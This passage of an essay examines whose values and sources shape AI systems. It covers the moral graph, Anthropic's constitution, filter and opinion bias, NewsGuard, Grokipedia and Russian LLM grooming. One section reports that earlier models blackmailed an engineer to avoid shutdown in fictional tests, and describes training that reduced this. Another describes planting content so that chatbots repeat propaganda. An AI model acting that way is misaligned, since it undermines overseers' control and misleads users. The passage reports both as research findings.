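*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Majority rule is a better basis for some principles than for others. People who have to live with AI systems have a claim to help decide how those systems treat them, whether or not they are especially wise, but they have no similar claim to settle by vote what a stranger owes her brother.

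Broad support can also favour statements with very little content. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, quote several that came out of the process, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Few people would vote against the first, but a model can't learn anything about loans from it. Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to pick weak examples, but the problem is general, because statements tend to get vaguer as they have to please more people.

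### The moral graph

Their alternative is to ask people which values are wiser, rather than which are more popular. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice because it matters in itself. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Wanting quiet reflects a value, while needing the restaurant to be open is only a practical requirement.

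The researchers recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the last asked what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The process then had four steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to.
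2. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of them and judged whether the person had become wiser.
4. If most participants agreed, the system drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

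Here, one value is "wiser" than a second if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first either clarifies what was important about the second or balances it against something else that matters. In the homework case, participants agreed that it was wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to instil discipline. The explanation in the story was that discipline had been a way to give the child a sense of achievement, and curiosity did that better. Participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other would mean caring about something different.

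To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the formula Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and patience wiser than curiosity. Counting wins would leave curiosity and patience tied at one each. PageRank instead passes part of each value's score to the value judged wiser. With the usual settings, discipline scores 0.18, curiosity 0.34 and patience 0.47. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking each person named the same question, instead of holding one big vote.

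Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process, which produced 85 values and 100 arrows in total. Almost all of them (97%) produced a values card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. When shown their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. Participants also rated the process higher than other people rated two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison.

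Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that their system could bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. They counted having had or considered an abortion as relevant experience, which participants mentioned in 60 interviews. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in those interviews. As the system added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the ranking by PageRank but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

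### Is a value that seems wiser really wiser?

The method avoids part of the credentials problem because participants don't have to identify a wise person. They only have to recognise a better consideration when someone shows it to them, which is often easier. For example, someone who has spent an hour looking for the right word may recognise it at once when a friend suggests it.

But the participants saw each consideration in a story that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably make the opposite change look wise too. For example, a parent who admires curiosity could learn the value of discipline when her son drops his third hobby. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A fairer test would use stories in both directions and check whether participants still favoured the same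 value. Without such a test, some of the arrows may reflect opinions from GPT-4's training text and raters.

The evidence about expertise is also limited, because it concerns only one value and one question. Experience of a dilemma isn't the same as good judgement about it, and people with that experience didn't agree. Their 60 interviews produced 20 different values, and "Informed Autonomy" appeared in only 22% of the interviews.

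One published interview shows another way agreement can arise. A participant first wrote that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. When questioned, she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and how her faith had matured since. The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because she thought other religions were false. In that part of the graph, participants judged another value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. It emphasises the user's own relationship with her faith and conscience.

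Klingefjord and colleagues see this as getting past an ideological slogan to the value underneath, and sometimes it surely is. But the woman had made a claim about what abortion is, and neither card includes it. If the claim is true, it matters more than anything on the cards. The graph may have reached agreement on abortion partly by leaving out what people disagree about.

The moral graph measures which changes of mind people find reasonable once they have heard a case for them, which is more useful than measuring popularity. This is evidence of wisdom, much as a good reputation among careful readers is evidence of a good book. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the paper doesn't show whether such a model would give people better advice.

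### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The public can read a written set of principles and argue with it, which it can't easily do with millions of ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts this as an advantage of Constitutional AI over training on the choices of crowdworkers. But the people who write the principles draw on sources of their own.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles drawn from documents such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Apple's terms of service were another source. The choice of documents mattered because a declaration written to restrain governments offers much guidance on torture but almost none on how to treat siblings.

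Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a long document that explains its reasons. The company now thinks a model can exercise good judgement in new situations only if it understands why Anthropic wants it to behave in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". By good values it means real care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct values. Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement might not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite people to manipulate the model.

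Anthropic wants Claude to draw this practical wisdom largely from the human ethical tradition, which Claude knows from its training text. The company describes the accumulated record of human culture, history and philosophy as a far better ethical resource than anything it could write itself. It wants Claude's ethics to be supported by deep strands of that tradition. Claude may reach new conclusions, but if its reasoning seriously conflicts with values that most people share, it should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong.

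That is a sensible safeguard against a clever argument for something terrible. But it would also have counted against people who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it, a drawback that Talat and colleagues would recognise. Anthropic evidently thinks this drawback is acceptable for now in a model that talks to millions of people, and it hopes that Claude can persuade people by argument where Claude understands more than they do.

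The tradition has conflicting strands, so Anthropic also has to choose among them. Where they disagree, it favours those that emphasise cooperation, compromise and fair terms between people who differ. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reads the constitution as thoroughly Aristotelian because it puts character and practical wisdom ahead of rules and calculation. That approach is respectable, but someone who believes that morality consists of obeying God's commands, or of producing as much wellbeing as possible, would have written a different constitution.

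The constitution therefore describes a good adviser more than it gives advice about the loan. It would lead Claude to take the children, the debts and the woman's own feelings seriously, but what Claude concludes from them depends mostly on what it learned from what people have written about brothers and money.

### Do principles carry over into behaviour?

Good principles achieve little if the model doesn't follow them. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, points out that earlier work had not tested how closely trained models follow individual principles.

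Anthropic has since published more direct evidence. Its earlier models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. According to the newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the behaviour came from the pretrained model, and later training hadn't corrected it because that training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would correct it.

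Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut misbehaviour on one test to about zero, although that training never placed the model itself in such a dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

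The reasons behind good responses seem to have mattered more than the responses themselves. A summary on the site Clauday reports that training on good responses alone lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included lowered it to 3%. It adds that three million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test. This fits Hills's point that a verdict without reasons helps little with the next case.

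However, these results concern conduct that almost everyone condemns, and people don't need a wise source to learn that blackmail is wrong. A model that has stopped blackmailing engineers has become more decent, but it may be no better at advising a woman on whether to help her brother.

A model may also do well in one setting but not in another, as happened when Anthropic trained a model directly on cases like the test. A model that imitates a judge or follows a moral graph could have the same weakness. It might discuss the loan carefully when the woman asks about it, but if she had also put it in charge of her bank account and her brother messaged it asking for the money, it might simply pay him.

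## Who decides which sources count, and who is left out?

A developer can give a model a written constitution, a panel of wise advisers or principles from the public, but the model has already learned most of what it knows from filtered web text. Whoever built the filter decided, perhaps without meaning to, whose writing the model would learn from.

### Whose writing gets through

OpenAI did not release the quality filter it used for GPT-3, so Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy. It favoured web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or pages popular on Reddit. The researchers ran their copy on articles from American high school newspapers and used each school's ZIP code to look up what kind of area it was in.

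The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas, so writing by students at poor rural schools was less likely to be selected. Gururangan and colleagues had expected wealthier schools to produce more formal, professional text because they have more resources. The filter's scores didn't match factual reliability or literary acclaim, so favoring these schools didn't make the model more accurate. Newer filters that score pages for educational value may have a similar bias, since rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style also raises its score.

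### Whose opinions come out

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with Americans who had answered 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. They took the probability a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people who chose that answer, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. For a question with N answers in order, the match is:

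alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

W measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale, in steps, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose 50% of widowed people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 30% disagree, while a model assigns those answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Moving 20% of the probability two steps gives a W of 0.4, so the alignment is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

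The answers given by models of the time differed from the American public's views about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Widowed people and people over 65 were among those whose views they reflected worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the gap.

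Atari, Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison across countries in *Which Humans?* (2023). Models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance fell as cultural distance from those societies grew (a correlation of −0.70).

Newer models still seem to have this bias. *The Economist* gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey, which has mapped moral beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981. Most of the models were on the individualist, self-expressive side of the map, according to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The magazine's chart shows them clustered among secular views, far from most countries' populations. The models also differed a good deal from one another, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together at the individualist extreme, so a model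 from a Chinese company doesn't necessarily have values typical of China.

A survey answer isn't the same as advice, but a model with these leanings might well start with the woman's right to protect herself from her brother. People in much of the world would start with what a family owes its members.

### What nobody wrote down

A developer who notices a bias like this can give neglected sources more weight. If source s makes claim x with frequency pₛ(x) and has weight wₛ, the model learns from the mixture:

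p(x) = Σ wₛ pₛ(x)

If no source in the collection makes the claim, every pₛ(x) is zero, and so is the total, whatever the weights.

Suppose that people in one mountain district never lend money to a relative who gambles. Instead, an aunt buys his grain and pays for his roof until the neighbours agree that he can handle cash again. Everyone there knows how this works and when it fails, but they have only ever talked about it, so an AI system couldn't learn it from web text, however that text was weighted.

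A model will still answer if someone from the district asks for advice. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* explains that a model with too little information about a culture tends to fill the gap with patterns from its dominant training data, much as people stereotype groups they hardly know. The reply may be so fluent that an outsider wouldn't notice anything missing.

Languages with little web text have almost the same problem. If a language has 500 documents online, repeating each one a thousand times in training adds no new text. The model is also limited to what the people who happened to write those documents chose to cover, and in many small languages much of the available text is Bible translation.

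Plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee good answers either. Greene, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked AI models who could vote in the US election, and when, where and how (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026). Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish, even though Spanish has far more web text than most languages.

Unwritten knowledge can reach a model only if somebody records it first. That takes money, time and the speakers' permission, which some communities may have good reasons to refuse.

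### Merit or an equal voice

People who want to select sources by merit object that equal weights preserve common errors, like the one about knuckle cracking. The same can happen with values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five older models on the World Values Survey. The less Western models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were also 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, particularly on the equality of women. The study judged this by regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa as well as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so its standard wasn't simply Western. But a critic could reply that governments wrote all of those documents, and that using them as the test already gives some sources more weight than others.

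Supporters of equal voice answer that whoever picks the experts will bring their own biases, as the builders of GPT-3's filter did. Institutions can also come under political control. Soviet biology under Lysenko had professors and academies, so a system that relied on credentials would have repeated their errors.

A small calculation shows how much depends on choosing well. Suppose ten people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and nine of them are each right 60% of the time. The developer believes that the tenth is an expert who is right 80% of the time. The best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the voter is right, so the expert's vote counts as much as 3.4 ordinary ones. These are the group's chances of being right, with a coin toss to settle ties:

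| | The tenth person is an expert | The tenth person is like the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 77.5% | 73.3% |
| 3.4 votes for the tenth person | 82.6% | 67.8% |

Giving an adviser extra weight raises accuracy by about five points if the adviser is a real expert and lowers it by slightly more if not. The extra weight therefore helps on average only if the developer chooses correctly a little more than half the time. A track record can show whether a weather forecaster is a real expert, but a developer who misjudged an adviser on family duty could make the system less accurate for years without finding out.

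People affected by a decision may also know things that experts miss. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but some farms were still restricted in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, and ignored much of what the farmers knew about their hills and flocks.

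A believer in merit can accept this example, because the farmers were experts on Cumbrian sheep and a good system would have given them more weight. That is a strong reply, but officials hadn't thought to count the farmers as experts, and asking everyone is one way to find such overlooked expertise.

The philosopher David Estlund raises a different objection, that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule them. His objection matters most when an AI system's answer will settle something for others, such as how a city spends its budget, and less when the woman asks for advice she is free to ignore.

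One compromise is to show several named traditions instead of a single ranking. A system asked about the loan could explain what a Catholic moralist and a utilitarian would each consider, and cite a source for each. This makes the choice of sources visible, and the woman might notice something she had missed. But somebody still has to decide which traditions to include and who speaks for each, and a tradition that nobody has written down won't appear. She may also pick whichever one agrees with her, as people often do with advisers when they can't check the answers.

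The compromise works badly for factual questions. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, calls Elon Musk's AI-written Grokipedia the "teach the controversy" encyclopedia. She complains that Grokipedia leaves it unclear whether vaccines cause autism and gives prominence to discredited researchers. A system that treated medical claims as rival traditions would do the same.

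### NewsGuard and the US government

The question of who may rate sources has reached the courts in the United States. NewsGuard sells its reliability ratings of news sites to advertisers and AI developers, among others. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, an essay that sides with NewsGuard, describes a 21-page demand for essentially every record the company had produced or received since 2018.

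The FTC alleges that the largest advertising agencies broke competition law by agreeing on common "brand safety" standards aimed at misinformation. It says that firms such as NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which also rates news sites, applied the misinformation label. In 2025 it allowed two of the agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that the new company didn't use such ratings. According to the R Street Institute, the first draft lacked that condition, and the FTC added it after a request from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score.

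NewsGuard sued the FTC in February, arguing that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression (NewsGuard, 2026). Its complaint quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on using the commission's coercive power to make publishers "Do what we say". The FTC had already rejected NewsGuard's claim that the demand was retaliation for the company's opinions.

The FTC withdrew the demand on April 17, 2026, but kept the restrictions on the agencies. FTC documents show that it has since finalised similar settlements with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and proposed one with another agency. NewsGuard appealed after a judge refused it an injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the FTC had caused. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

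Researchers could test whether NewsGuard is unfair to conservative sites by checking a random sample of claims from sites on both sides. The existing evidence is indirect. NewsGuard's ratings hardly changed the composite that Lin, Lasser and colleagues built from other raters' scores, so the company isn't an outlier, though all the raters could share a bias. Whatever the FTC's motives, its concern about common standards is reasonable in one respect. If every AI developer bought ratings from the same company, one mistaken rating would affect every chatbot.

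The government has also set requirements for the models themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, but it could still affect those products, because a developer might not want to train a separate model for the government.

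The two principles can conflict. A truthful answer will favour one side when politicians disagree about a checkable fact. If they disagree about values, a model can describe the positions evenly, but it can't advise the woman about her brother without giving some values more weight than others. The order does allow ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a model could still take the approach of naming traditions.

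### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 because Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal. A language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides which reader corrections to accept. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared 883,858 articles, nearly everything on the site at launch, with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia's text was derived from Wikipedia, but it cited very different sources. DiResta quotes a finding by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis that nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. This comparison favours Wikipedia, because its own editors compiled the blacklist and avoid citing the sources on it.

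Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia by reading their articles about him. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports finding no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600. A second Grokipedia article confused his life with that of a baseball manager of the same name. But Adair also thinks Wikipedia's article dwells on trivial events and lacks any criticism of his work, and that Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web. His biography is a tiny sample, although he can check every claim in it better than anyone else.

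In the summer, DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no corrections accepted or rejected after late April (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, 2026). More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting for review, and xAI had announced nothing. Updates resumed in late September. Wikipedia's editors also make mistakes and have biases, but they argue in public and anyone can see what they changed. Letting everyone contribute doesn't give everyone an equal voice, though. On Grokipedia, 13 people had made 42.6% of the human suggestions.

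Chatbots spread Grokipedia's influence beyond its own readers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, roughly one for every 70 citations of Wikipedia. In tests by the *Guardian*, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. A chatbot that finds the same claim in both encyclopedias may also treat them as independent sources when one copied the other.

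### Planting sources for chatbots

Once people know what a system gives weight to, they can try to produce it. They can publish a claim on hundreds of sites if repetition counts, or try to get it onto a respectable site if reputation counts. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites run from Moscow that publishes pro-Kremlin claims in bulk. It seems to be aimed mainly at the crawlers and search engines that supply AI systems, rather than at human readers.

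In early 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Russian disinformation network Pravda 33% of the time. In November 2026 the Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka still cited that figure in *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* as evidence that the network had got into Western models.

Later studies report very different results. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. But the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral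 Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but small samples can't explain a gap this large. Even with only 128 answers from each model, the margin of error on 70% is about 8 points, or somewhat more if several answers were to the same question. The choice of questions matters more, because the Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream news hardly mentions.

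One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. It had not, so mainstream outlets had no capture to report. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude repeated the claim but added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media. The 70% includes careful answers like that one. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers.

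A study by the think tank Demos falls between these results. It looked at claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions and found that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

The language of a question also makes a large difference to which sources an assistant cites. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones, so Latvia's Russian speakers got worse sources than their neighbours. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but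 rarely mentioned the sources' links to a state. Because the share of such citations didn't rise before the election and so few were to the Pravda network, the researchers blame the way assistants retrieve sources more than any coordinated campaign.

Together, the studies suggest that the network has little effect on most answers, but propaganda can still dominate where no other sources are available. Some caution is sensible because several auditors have something to sell or promote. NewsGuard sells ratings, the Global Disinformation Index recommends lists of sites to exclude, and Greene and Shapiro want support for tools like their own.

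Data voids are hard to fix by weighting because weights are relative. If a planted page with a weight of 0.1 competes with three news reports weighted 0.75 each, it gets 0.1/2.35, or about 4%, of the total. If it is the only page on the subject, it gets 100%, however low its weight. The Global Disinformation Index tried excluding 191 known sites from Claude's searches. This cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because the same claims had already spread to other sites.

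A fixed minimum standard for sources would help more than a better ranking. If no source meets it, the system can tell the user so, as the Icelandic system with the vetted library usually did. But the standard would exclude a village's only website along with the propagandist's.

Developers could make manipulation harder by keeping secret how much weight they give each source. Dishonest sites can study the nine criteria NewsGuard publishes, but so can Newsmax's lawyers and anyone else who thinks a rating is unfair. If the weights were secret, the editor of a small paper in Cumbria might never learn that chatbots had stopped citing it.
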